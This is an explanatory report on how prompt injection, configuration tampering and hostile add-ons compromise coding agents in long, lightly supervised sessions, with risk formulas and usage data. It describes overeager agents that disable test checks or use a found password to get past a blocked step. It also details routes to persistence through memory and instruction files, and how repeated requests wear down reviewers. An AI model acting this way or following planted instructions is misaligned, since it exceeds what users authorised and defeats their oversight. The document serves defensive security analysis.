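# Long-running coding agents with little human oversight: what changes when one is compromised

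## How coding agents work, who approves their actions, and how outsiders can take them over

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by reading files, running commands and calling other tools in a loop. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request, and the agent works on it with much the same access to the machine as the developer has. It also reads a lot of material written by other people, such as open-source code, bug reports and web pages. An agent is compromised when an outsider directs some of what it does, or some of what the software running it does. Developers now let agents run for longer and approve fewer of their actions one by one.

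### One failing test, step by step

In Anthropic's example of the loop, a developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests for one file, auth.ts. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model this request along with the vendor's instructions, a description of each available tool, and any instruction files. An instruction file is a text file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that holds lasting guidance about a project. The agent loads it automatically.

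The model answers with a tool call, which is a single action for the harness to carry out, in this case running the test suite. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file, and the harness returns their contents. Next, the model requests an edit to the source and a second run of the tests, which all pass. Finally, the model writes a short message with no tool call, and the loop stops.

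The harness, not the model, keeps the record of all this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness in OpenAI's agent appends each tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again, so every prompt contains the whole previous prompt plus whatever is new. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message, which can include hundreds of tool calls. (Anthropic uses "turn" for one pass round the loop, and so counts four turns in the test repair.) A session is one continuous piece of work that may contain many turns, and its history accumulates across all of them. When that history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Until then, a sentence that came in with the second tool call is still part of the model's input at the fortieth.

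### Why a model can take a stranger's text for an instruction

Even for this small repair, the model read the typed request, the instruction file, the source code with its comments, and the test output. For a harder bug, it would also have read web pages and old bug reports. Only the request was certain to come from the user. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes all of this text as entering in a single stream of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, with no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. A well-built database program receives commands and data separately, so it can treat a customer's name as a name whatever words it contains. A language model doesn't have this separation. In a prompt injection, an outsider takes advantage of this by planting instructions in material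 that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

The claim that there is no boundary needs some qualification, because labels do exist. Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results have their own type. But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give a piece of text, and the model may weigh it wrongly. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of research on these attacks, concludes that training models to rank their sources reduces the problem without removing it. A label also doesn't always reflect who wrote the text. Codex gathers its standing "user instructions" from several places and inserts them under the same role as the typed request, so if an outsider has altered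 one of those places, the outsider's text gets the same priority as the user's request.

A coding agent that ignored every instruction it found in a file would be a poor programmer. It has to act on README files that explain how to build the software, error messages that name a missing package, and bug reports that list the steps to reproduce a fault. Helpful guidance often differs from a planted instruction only in the writer's purpose, which may not show in the wording. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker needs no malicious code, since a neutrally worded sentence can pass for another project requirement.

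### Who approves a tool call

After the model chooses a tool call, the harness can ask a person to approve it before running it. This request is called a permission prompt. The rules about when to ask are part of the harness, not the model. Anthropic says that text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shapes what Claude tries to do but does not change what Claude Code allows.

In the strictest setups, a person approves nearly every action. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but reads run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. So a developer who reviews every command still does not review the step where the model reads text planted in a project file, and can only judge what the agent does afterwards.

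Auto-approval is any setting that lets tool calls run without a person approving each one. A developer can write an allow-rule for a single command, such as the one that runs the tests, or let the agent edit files in the project folder without asking while still requiring approval for most other commands. Together, these permissions can allow more than each appears to allow separately. A test command runs whatever code the test files contain, so an agent that may both edit files and run tests can execute code it wrote without asking for approval. In plan mode, the agent explores and proposes a plan, and a person's approval of that plan can allow many later tool calls.

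In some modes, software reviews the agent's actions instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the riskier tool calls. Anthropic has made this mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Codex has a similar arrangement based on its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can touch. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that decides on eligible requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. Actions that stay inside the sandbox go ahead without extra review.

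Bypass mode in Claude Code turns off permission checks, with a few exceptions such as rules the user has set to explicitly require a prompt. Anthropic warns that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions, and recommends it only inside isolated environments. Turning off approvals doesn't have to remove an agent's other limits, however. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, users can turn off approval requests under any sandbox setting, so an agent can run without asking anyone and still have no network access. A separate option removes both the approvals and the sandbox.

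None of these modes, including Manual, guarantees that a person is present. Someone at the keyboard can interrupt the agent at any time in any mode, but there may be nobody to interrupt it in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages code after each change. Unattended runs can still have checks. When a script starts Claude Code without setting a permission mode, the session begins in Manual mode, and the harness denies calls that need approval unless the owner has arranged another way to approve them. Claude Code also has a mode for pipelines that denies nearly every call that would otherwise prompt someone, which restricts the agent to actions that need no approval or that its owner has approved in advance. Other unattended runs use bypass mode inside an isolated container.

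Scheduled tasks can run without anyone starting them by hand. Anthropic lets users save a prompt with code repositories and connections to other services, and runs it in the cloud at a set time, when another program calls it, or when something happens on the code-hosting site GitHub. The owner doesn't choose a permission mode, though a run can sometimes stop and wait for an answer. What the session can affect depends on the repositories, network access and connections that the owner includes. The session treats the saved prompt as its assignment, but not as consent to particular actions during the run, and any text that a calling program sends is labeled as untrusted. A run can also start when someone opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Strangers can usually open pull requests on a public repository, so unless the owner filters these events, an outsider may influence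 when the session starts and part of what it reads.

### Three routes to compromise, and how long each one lasts

The most direct way to take over an agent is to plant text in the material it works with. Maloyan and Namiot list places where this text can sit, including code comments, bug reports, pull requests, documentation and web pages. In the test repair, an attacker could use a comment in the source file or a line that a third-party library prints while the tests run. The text can influence the agent beyond the session, even though a new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window and no conversation history. If the developer resumes the old session, the harness restores everything in it, including the planted text. The comment remains in the source file, where the agent may read it again in the next session. The agent may also have made a note in the automatic memory that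 Claude Code keeps for each project. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of this memory, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. Anthropic specially protects most of the agent's configuration files, but not the Markdown files in the memory folder, at least outside a restricted session.

An outsider can also use configuration tampering, which is an unauthorised change to an agent's instruction files, settings, plugins or tool connections. A line added to an instruction file is only text that the model may or may not follow, whereas a changed setting can alter what the harness permits. Both kinds of file are designed to persist after the session ends, and an altered file in a shared repository can reach every colleague who downloads the project. Instruction files are also useful to an attacker within a long session. Compaction may drop a restriction that the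 user typed early on, such as an order not to publish anything yet, but Anthropic re-sends the contents of CLAUDE.md with every request, including any lines an attacker has added.

The attacker does not need prior access to these files. Planted text can lead the agent to edit its own configuration, so reading the text once can have a lasting effect. Maloyan and Namiot class this as a persistent attack, along with corrupted memory and operating-system backdoors. To defend against it, Codex's default sandbox makes the agent's configuration folders read-only where they exist. Claude Code also applies separate rules to writes in such places. If a project's settings file selects auto mode or bypass mode, Claude Code ignores that selection, although allow-rules for particular commands can come from the same file.

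The remaining route is tampered software, which does not require the attacker to manipulate the model. Plugins and other add-ons can contain code that runs alongside the model. Anthropic notes that a mod, an add-on whose code runs as part of Claude Code, can approve some tool calls that the software would otherwise deny or refer to the user. A hostile mod could therefore remove a check while the model behaved normally. If the agent program itself is hostile, the attacker also controls the permission system.

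Connections to outside services involve both text and software. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Each tool's description goes into the prompt, where it can carry planted instructions, and the tool itself is a program that someone else may run. Bolin adds that Codex's sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own guardrails, and that a server can change the tools it provides mid-conversation. A connection that was harmless when the user approved it may therefore become harmful later. Tampered add-ons and connections persist across sessions until someone removes or replaces them. Even after they are removed, a password stolen through them works until its owner changes it.

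### Mistakes and overeager actions

Agents also do damage with no outsider involved. Some of this damage is accidental, as when an agent deletes a folder because it wrongly took the contents for leftovers from an earlier build. In overeager action, by contrast, the agent understands the task but goes beyond what its user authorised in order to finish it. It may disable the check that a test performs, or use a password it came across to get past a blocked step. OpenAI attributes this partly to the agent's role of completing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

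An agent might overwrite a team's shared code history because it misread the state of the project, because that was the quickest way to finish, or because a planted comment led it to. The tool call is the same in all three cases, so an investigator needs the surrounding record to tell them apart. OpenAI uses the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions to separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that its security team should pursue.

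Developers often rely on one safeguard for all of these failures. Auto mode's classifier, for example, is supposed to block both actions that exceed the user's request and actions that seem to stem from hostile content. But a safeguard that works well against one kind of failure may not work well against another. A reviewer that catches most mistakes could still miss many attacks, because an attacker can study the reviewer and choose wording that makes the resulting action look routine. On the other hand, a reviewer that compares actions with the user's request might find attacks easier to spot than overeager attempts to fulfill it, because planted instructions often have nothing to do with the request. Only tests that include an attacker can show which effect is larger. Results for a sandbox carry over more readily from one kind of failure to another, because a properly blocked network connection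 stays blocked whatever led the agent to try it.

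## Why longer and less supervised sessions could raise the stakes

When sessions are longer and checked less often, an outsider may be more likely to take over the agent at some point and may do more harm afterward. The chance of a takeover depends mostly on how much untrusted material the agent reads and how well it resists planted instructions, while the harm depends on what the agent can access and how long it takes someone to notice.

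### How the likelihood adds up

Suppose a share q of the items an agent reads (files, web pages, tool outputs) carries an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability s. Each item then compromises the agent with probability qs. If the items are independent, the chance that none of n items does so is (1 − qs)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − qs)^n.

In an example with invented numbers, one item in a thousand carries an attack (q = 0.1%) and one attack in twenty succeeds (s = 5%). An agent that reads 20 items has about a 0.1% chance of being compromised, and one that reads 2,000 has about a 9.5% chance. As long as the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of items the agent reads.

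In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use the same kind of formula but count actions instead of items read. If each consequential tool call has a chance h of being harmful, and T of these calls happen before anyone reviews them, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Doubling T can at most double this chance, so they are wrong to say that it raises the chance more than proportionally when h is small.

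Now add a reviewer, human or automated, who catches a share c of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. By blocking the tool calls that those attacks lead to, the reviewer reduces qs to qs(1 − c). With the same invented numbers and 2,000 items, the chance that at least one attack gets through looks like this:

| Share caught (c) | Chance that an attack gets through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
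| 90% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The risk depends on the reviewer's miss rate, 1 − c. A reviewer whose catch rate falls from 99% to 90% lets through ten times as many attacks, while one whose catch rate falls from 50% to 41% lets through only about a fifth more. When a developer goes from reviewed sessions of 20 items (with c at 90%) to unreviewed sessions of 2,000, the extra items and the lack of review both add risk, and the risk per session rises from about 0.01% to 9.5%.

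### What happens when attackers try again

The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier outcomes. Several tests give success rates for both one attempt and many, so this assumption can be checked.

In one of these tests, run by the security firm Gray Swan, a single very strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases and 100 attempts got past it in 63%, according to the news site The Decoder. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes newer results for several models. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of agents that browse the web, began with a fixed attack on each of 1,024 tasks and then revised it for up to 64 attempts. The last column below gives the calculated success rate if every attempt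 had the same independent chance as the first.

| Model tested | Source | One attempt | Many attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier | 3.1% | 20.0% (15) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | almost 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 30.66% (up to 64) | 73% |
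| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 65.23% (up to 64) | 27% |

So the simple formula is wrong in both directions. In most rows it overstates how much repeated attempts help, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and never works in the other half, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average, but even a thousand attempts will never break more than half of the scenarios. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found this pattern in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a defence that marks untrusted text. The best type of attack succeeded 44% of the time. From the rates for each task, they calculated that at least one of ten attempts would succeed only 60% of the time, where a uniform rate of 44% would give more than 99%.

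Many attempts may also be the same attack in different words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The model retrained on the larger collection was nevertheless easier to hijack with attacks it had not seen. The researchers partly attribute this to the tools reusing a trick once it worked.

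GPT-5.5's row shows the opposite pattern because the attacker learned. The fixed attacks almost never worked on it, but the revised ones worked on nearly two-thirds of the tasks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of learning at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen AI agents shared notes and a leaderboard of their best attempts as they tried to make a target model call an unrelated tool. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attackers broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within the full budget of 320. At a constant success rate, 13 at the halfway stage would have become about 26 by the end, so the attackers seem to have improved as they went, although with 100 scenarios some of the gap could be chance. The test actions were harmless, and the team had switched off Google's protections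 outside the model.

Attackers also applied what they learned on one target to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 35% of scenarios when the attackers started each one without stored strategies, but only 5% when they could save and reuse what had worked. By contrast, three weaker Gemini models playing the attacker never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. A model therefore has no single value of s, because s depends on who is attacking and how much they have already learned.

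None of these curves shows how risk grows with session length. In most of the tests, the attacker sees a result and tries again. Someone who plants a comment in a code repository may get no feedback from the developer's session, but they can rehearse on their own copy of the agent and publish only the wording that worked. Rehearsal raises s by the same amount regardless of session length.

*The Show-Up Attack* (2026) comes closer to a long session. It tested attacks by subagents, agents to which a supervising agent delegates work, over a continuous series of tasks with history and memory preserved. The chance that at least one attack succeeded against the model Kimi-K3 rose from about 20% with one attack to nearly 90% with nine, even though ordinary tasks came in between. That is about what would be expected if each attack independently had a 20% chance of success. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash,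 the success rate reached 100% by the third attack.

There is also evidence that s can be very low in narrow settings. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, though the same model did very badly with a graphical interface. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and nobody got it to leak a secret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If s in the invented example were 0.05% instead of 5%, reading 2,000 items would be no riskier than reading 20 at 5%. Better models could therefore offset the risk from a great deal of extra reading, provided they also resist attackers who have prepared for them.

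### What changes when the same work is split up

Suppose a developer divides the 2,000-item session into 100 sessions of 20 items. The agent still reads 2,000 items, so under the formula, the chance of at least one compromise across all the sessions is still 9.5%.

Starting a new session could help in a way that the formula leaves out. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) treats a long run as a log containing untrusted sources, such as fetched documents, and sensitive actions, such as sending a message. The danger is that a source leads to a later action the user never requested. If reading sources and taking sensitive actions alternate, a run ten times as long contains about a hundred times as many pairs of a source and a later action. A new session breaks the links between earlier sources and later actions unless something carries the planted text across. Compaction within one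 long session may not break them. *OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long autonomous tasks, warns that the system's compressed history keeps summarised instructions from one subtask to the next.

But those pairs may not all be equally dangerous. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini followed a planted instruction in 12 of 20 trials when it arrived with the first tool result, 4 of 20 with the second, 2 of 20 with the third, and none after that. If that held generally, an agent deep into its work would be harder to divert. But this was a small test of an old model over a handful of steps, so it doesn't show what happens after several hours. It is still unclear whether the length of a session, apart from how much the agent reads, makes an attack more or less likely to succeed.

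A long session removes the human checkpoints that would fall between shorter ones. At the end of a short session, the developer usually looks at the result, perhaps reads through the changes, and decides what to ask for next, even if every tool call ran without approval. A long session can keep such checkpoints if the agent stops to ask questions or someone looks in on it, so the time between checks matters more than the length of the session.

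### How the damage grows

Time to detection is the easiest part of the damage to calculate. If a compromise happens at a random moment and nobody checks until the session ends, the attacker has 5 minutes on average in a 10-minute session and 4 hours in an 8-hour one. If the 2,000 items from the example are one 8-hour day of work, running them in a single unchecked session with a 9.5% chance of compromise gives an attacker about 23 expected minutes of control per day. With checks every 10 minutes that always catch the compromise, the same 9.5% chance gives about half a minute.

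Checks can miss a compromise. If each check finds it only one time in ten, the average delay rises from 5 minutes to 95, still well short of 4 hours. But this assumes the checks are independent, and an attack that escapes one check will probably escape the next. Attackers have reason to hide, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public attack competition, separately measures whether the agent's visible response concealed the attack. A developer who reads only the agent's closing message could miss such an attack. Checks can also be much further apart than a working day. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a five-step autonomy scale on which one step has people review logs once a day, which would mean an average wait of 12 hours.

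Four hours of control isn't necessarily 48 times as harmful as five minutes. An agent can copy a password in seconds, and a prompt discovery helps only if the owner can change the password before anyone uses it. Searching a company's systems or altering many projects takes longer, so there an early discovery saves more. Nagaraj and Lee put this into their model by breaking expected harm into three factors:

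- the probability of a harmful action;
- its severity, which they set as magnitude × (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected;
- its "blast radius", meaning the accounts, records or systems within the action's scope, which is close to what "reach" means here.

If nobody can undo an action, ψ is zero. Detecting the action faster doesn't reduce the harm it has already done, so the only way to avoid that harm is to prevent the action. Reach also has to include permissions the agent holds but rarely uses, because an attacker may use them.

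An attack worsens all three factors at once. It makes harmful actions more likely, may suppress the records that would reveal them, and may gain access to more systems. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, attacks began in 3% of half a million runs. Multiplying the separate averages of the three factors gave an expected financial loss of $838 per run, but the true average was $1,775, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of runs. Nagaraj and Lee chose the settings for illustration, so the dollar amounts are not estimates for real coding agents. But multiplying averages can understate real losses too, and a company that estimates detection times from ordinary mistakes will probably be too optimistic about attacks.

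Longer runs can also affect how likely a failure is, as well as how much harm it does. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) assumes that automation affects only the harm a failure causes, not the chance of one. It notes that this assumption may not hold when automated systems handle more decisions. Coding agents are a likely example, since an unsupervised agent can read far more in a day. The paper also notes that an agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them.

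Short sessions offer less protection if an attacker's instruction persists between them. An instruction placed in the agent's memory or an instruction file can keep the attacker in place for weeks, even if each session lasts only 10 minutes. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) apply the exposure formula to this problem in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. If each contact with outside content has a probability p of leaving something harmful in memory that later sessions can retrieve, the chance of at least one such entry after N contacts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Without detection or deletion, this chance approaches certainty as N grows. They describe this as a stylised model and note that checking what enters memory, or deleting it later, interrupts the process.

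An altered setting can also change the risk of all later actions. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, since patched, that let planted text switch on auto-approval for later actions. In the formula, one successful attack would have removed the human reviewer and set that person's c to zero for every later attack.

A compromised session may also multiply the damage by passing the attacker's instructions to its subagents or writing them into a repository that colleagues' agents read. If each compromised session compromises 0.5 others on average, the expected total is two sessions, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at one or above it grows without limit in this simple calculation. Nagaraj and Lee find a comparable threshold in their model of connected agents and suggest that separating the agents from one another can keep an outbreak below it. Spread isn't automatic,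 though. In a very small test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent in a group chat revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it.

### If people approve almost everything anyway

A sceptic could object that human checks have almost no value in practice. Gal Weizman, a security researcher who found flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools, told Help Net Security in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" when a tool asks whether to trust a project folder, so the prompt gives "zero protection". If people treat permission prompts the same way, c is close to zero and removing the prompts adds little risk. With c at 5%, removing them would raise the risk in the 2,000-item example from 9.1% to 9.5%. An automated reviewer that caught more than the person did would make the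 unattended session safer than the supervised one. Liu and colleagues also list flaws in several coding tools that attackers could exploit before the developer saw a warning.

This is a serious argument, but a high approval rate doesn't establish it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A developer who refuses nine of those and nothing else approves 99.91% of requests, while one who approves everything approves 100%. The two developers would look almost identical in usage logs unless someone knew which requests were dangerous.

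An attack's chance of getting past a reviewer also depends on how many of its requests must be approved. If it needs five approvals in a row, a reviewer who catches 20% of malicious requests will approve all five only 33% of the time, assuming the decisions are independent. They may well not be, since someone who accepts the first step has a reason to accept the next. If any one of ten requests would be enough, even a reviewer who catches 90% will approve at least one 65% of the time, under the same assumption.

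Aljumaily and colleagues simulated that harder situation, in which a fully compromised model keeps making requests. The simulated reviewer starts with a 90% catch rate, which falls as routine requests cause fatigue and as the attacker repeats requests. With no other barrier, the attacker eventually got a severe action past the reviewer in every run. Even when the catch rate stayed at 90%, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of runs. When the catch rate could fall, refusing every request after the first reduced the attacker's success rate from 100% to 17.3%. These results rest on assumptions about the reviewer, not measurements of real people, but they suggest that limiting repeated requests could matter as much as the reviewer's attentiveness.

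Some human contact is also worth keeping even if approval prompts work badly. A person who approves every command may still notice an unfamiliar website in the output, or wonder why a small repair is taking an hour, and stop the session. The compromise would then be detected sooner, though a count of refused requests would not show it. But a developer worn down by prompts may pay less attention to everything else, in which case fewer, better-timed checks would protect more than constant ones.

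An experiment could decide between these views by giving developers realistic work containing rare, harmless test attacks, and having people and automated reviewers judge the same dangerous actions. It would need to vary the time between human checks while keeping the total amount people read the same, include attackers who had studied the reviewers, and record how many attacks were caught and how quickly. If people caught almost none of the planted actions, and frequent checks found compromises no sooner than a single check at the end, the sceptic would be right that little is lost. If people often stopped a compromised session early despite approving nearly everything, long unattended sessions would remove a protection that approval rates don't measure.

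## Usage data: how long coding agents run and how closely people watch them

How much risk longer sessions add depends on how long people leave their agents alone. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can follow a session there from start to finish. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, but it could only examine those calls one at a time.

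Anthropic measured turn lengths, approvals and interruptions directly in Claude Code. For other findings, such as how complex a task was or why a user stepped in, it relied on Claude's judgments of the records. Anthropic checked these judgments against internal data where it could, but its researchers could not read the underlying conversations because of privacy constraints.

### How long an agent works before it stops

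The study times each turn from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

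The length of the longest turns then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of Claude Code users changed as their number doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from holiday moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the length of the longest turns depends on who is using the agent and for what, as well as on what the agent can do.

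Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of the rise, because turn length climbed smoothly instead of jumping at each release. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work, and the product itself improved. The data can't separate these causes. Turn length can also understate growth in the amount of work done, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and subagents can work at the same time. A 45-minute turn in January may therefore have involved more reading, and so more exposure to planted instructions, than one of the same length the previous October.

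Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives figures for whole sessions, based on about 400,000 interactive ones between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. An ordinary session therefore had roughly 40 actions, many of them edits or commands that bring in little outside text. This puts most sessions closer to the hypothetical 20-item session in the earlier calculation than to the 2,000-item one.

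But Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours per user per week, so the actions in short sessions add up. Fifty sessions of 40 actions each would total 2,000 actions. As in the earlier example, splitting work into shorter sessions doesn't by itself lower the total chance of a compromise.

### Later figures, and why they look longer

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports Claude Code telemetry from spring 2026, collected from companies that use Jellyfish's analytics. Run times had a median of 1 minute, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

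These figures don't establish that the longest turns doubled again after January. Jellyfish's data covers one analytics company's customers rather than all Claude Code users, and it measures a turn differently. It counts the time until just before the user's next input, including idle gaps, so it may include time when the agent has finished and the user is away. It also counts in whole minutes and adds one, so the shortest possible result is 1 minute. The median therefore shows only that most turns were very short.

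Jellyfish also credits a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, with lengthening the longest runs. This claim deserves little weight, because Jellyfish's chart shows runs on Opus 4.7 starting in mid-March, about a month before Anthropic's weekly digest, *What's new*, announced the model's arrival in Claude Code. The chart also shows Opus 4.7 settling near 90 minutes by late April, which is within the range it gives for the previous model.

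Jellyfish examined a small sample of the longest runs. One agent had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for a build pipeline to finish. Another woke every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. An agent isn't reading while it waits, so these hours add little to the chance of a compromise, but they do lengthen the time before anyone looks. If the first agent had sent an attacker a password just before the wait began, the attacker would have had three hours to use it.

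### Running time is not task difficulty

These numbers are much smaller than a better-known measure of AI progress, the "time horizon". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses this term for the length of task that a model completes half the time. At the time of the February study, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly 5 hours. Anthropic compared this with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes.

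METR's five-hour figure means that Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person five hours. The model may finish such a task in far less time. Jellyfish confuses human working time with agent running time when it takes METR's trend to mean that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, whereas in everyday use Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it.

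Anthropic says the two measures aren't directly comparable, but concludes from them that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true of completing tasks, but it doesn't follow that the extra autonomy would be safe around hostile material, because neither measure includes an attacker. An agent could finish a five-hour task perfectly and also follow a malicious instruction it found in a bug report.

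### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In the February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each action before it runs rarely needs to stop the agent midway. Someone with more experience lets it work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, good oversight doesn't require approving every action, so long as a person can intervene when it matters. Anthropic recommends that policymakers not mandate such approval.

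This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. More experienced users may interrupt more often because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Heavy users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Some of the rise in auto-approval could have occurred because cautious people used the tool less, even if nobody changed their habits.

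A developer who interrupts an agent must have been watching it, but a session without interruptions may or may not have been watched. If experienced users have an independent 9% chance of interrupting each turn, about 69% of their four-turn sessions will have no interruption. The logs of those sessions look the same whether the developer was following every step or was in a meeting.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 user interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other listed reasons were that the user had enough help to go on alone, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. No listed reason was that an action looked suspicious. The list covers only 68% of interruptions, and a user who corrects an odd detour might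 stop an attack without recognising it. Still, people seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work, so a higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they would catch an intruder.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in interruptions is measured per turn and compares users with different amounts of experience, so the two findings are compatible. The staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct. That is good for productivity, but each correction also meant that a person looked at the session, and this happened less often for reasons unrelated to whether an attack was under way.

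Longer work appears to get less human attention in other data too. On the public API, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement in records where there was none. Jellyfish classes 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. But Jellyfish measures supervision by the share of time the user is active, and a turn is by definition a stretch without user input, so a long turn will nearly always score low even if the developer watches all of it.

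In Jellyfish's data, long turns with low supervision added a net average of about 11,800 lines of code, while long turns with high supervision added about 1,000. A developer can't check 11,800 new lines as closely as 1,000, so the review at the end of a long run may be weaker in the cases where it is the only review.

### Who chooses the commands

The June study also examined who made each meaningful decision in a session. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it also made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of execution.

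A planted instruction usually takes effect while the agent is working, as an extra command or an unexpected upload. Someone who sets the goal and checks the result may be in charge of the project and still never look at the step where the attack happens.

### What people allow in their settings

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of how much people let agents do without approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly equivalent because it can run whatever code the agent gives it. The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all active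 users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent close to free use of the shell; otherwise, about half had.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines two very different choices, since someone who clicks "don't ask again" for the command that runs their tests gives up much less oversight than someone who switches off the permission checks.

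The clearest of the settings figures is that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. It doesn't show whether the agents were running in isolated environments, as Anthropic advises. An attacker gains much less from compromising a session in a disposable container with no passwords than one on a developer's own laptop. Comparing the 25% with the February study's 20% to 40% also wouldn't show a trend, because that study measured auto-approval, which is broader than bypass mode, and its figures depend on how experienced the user is.

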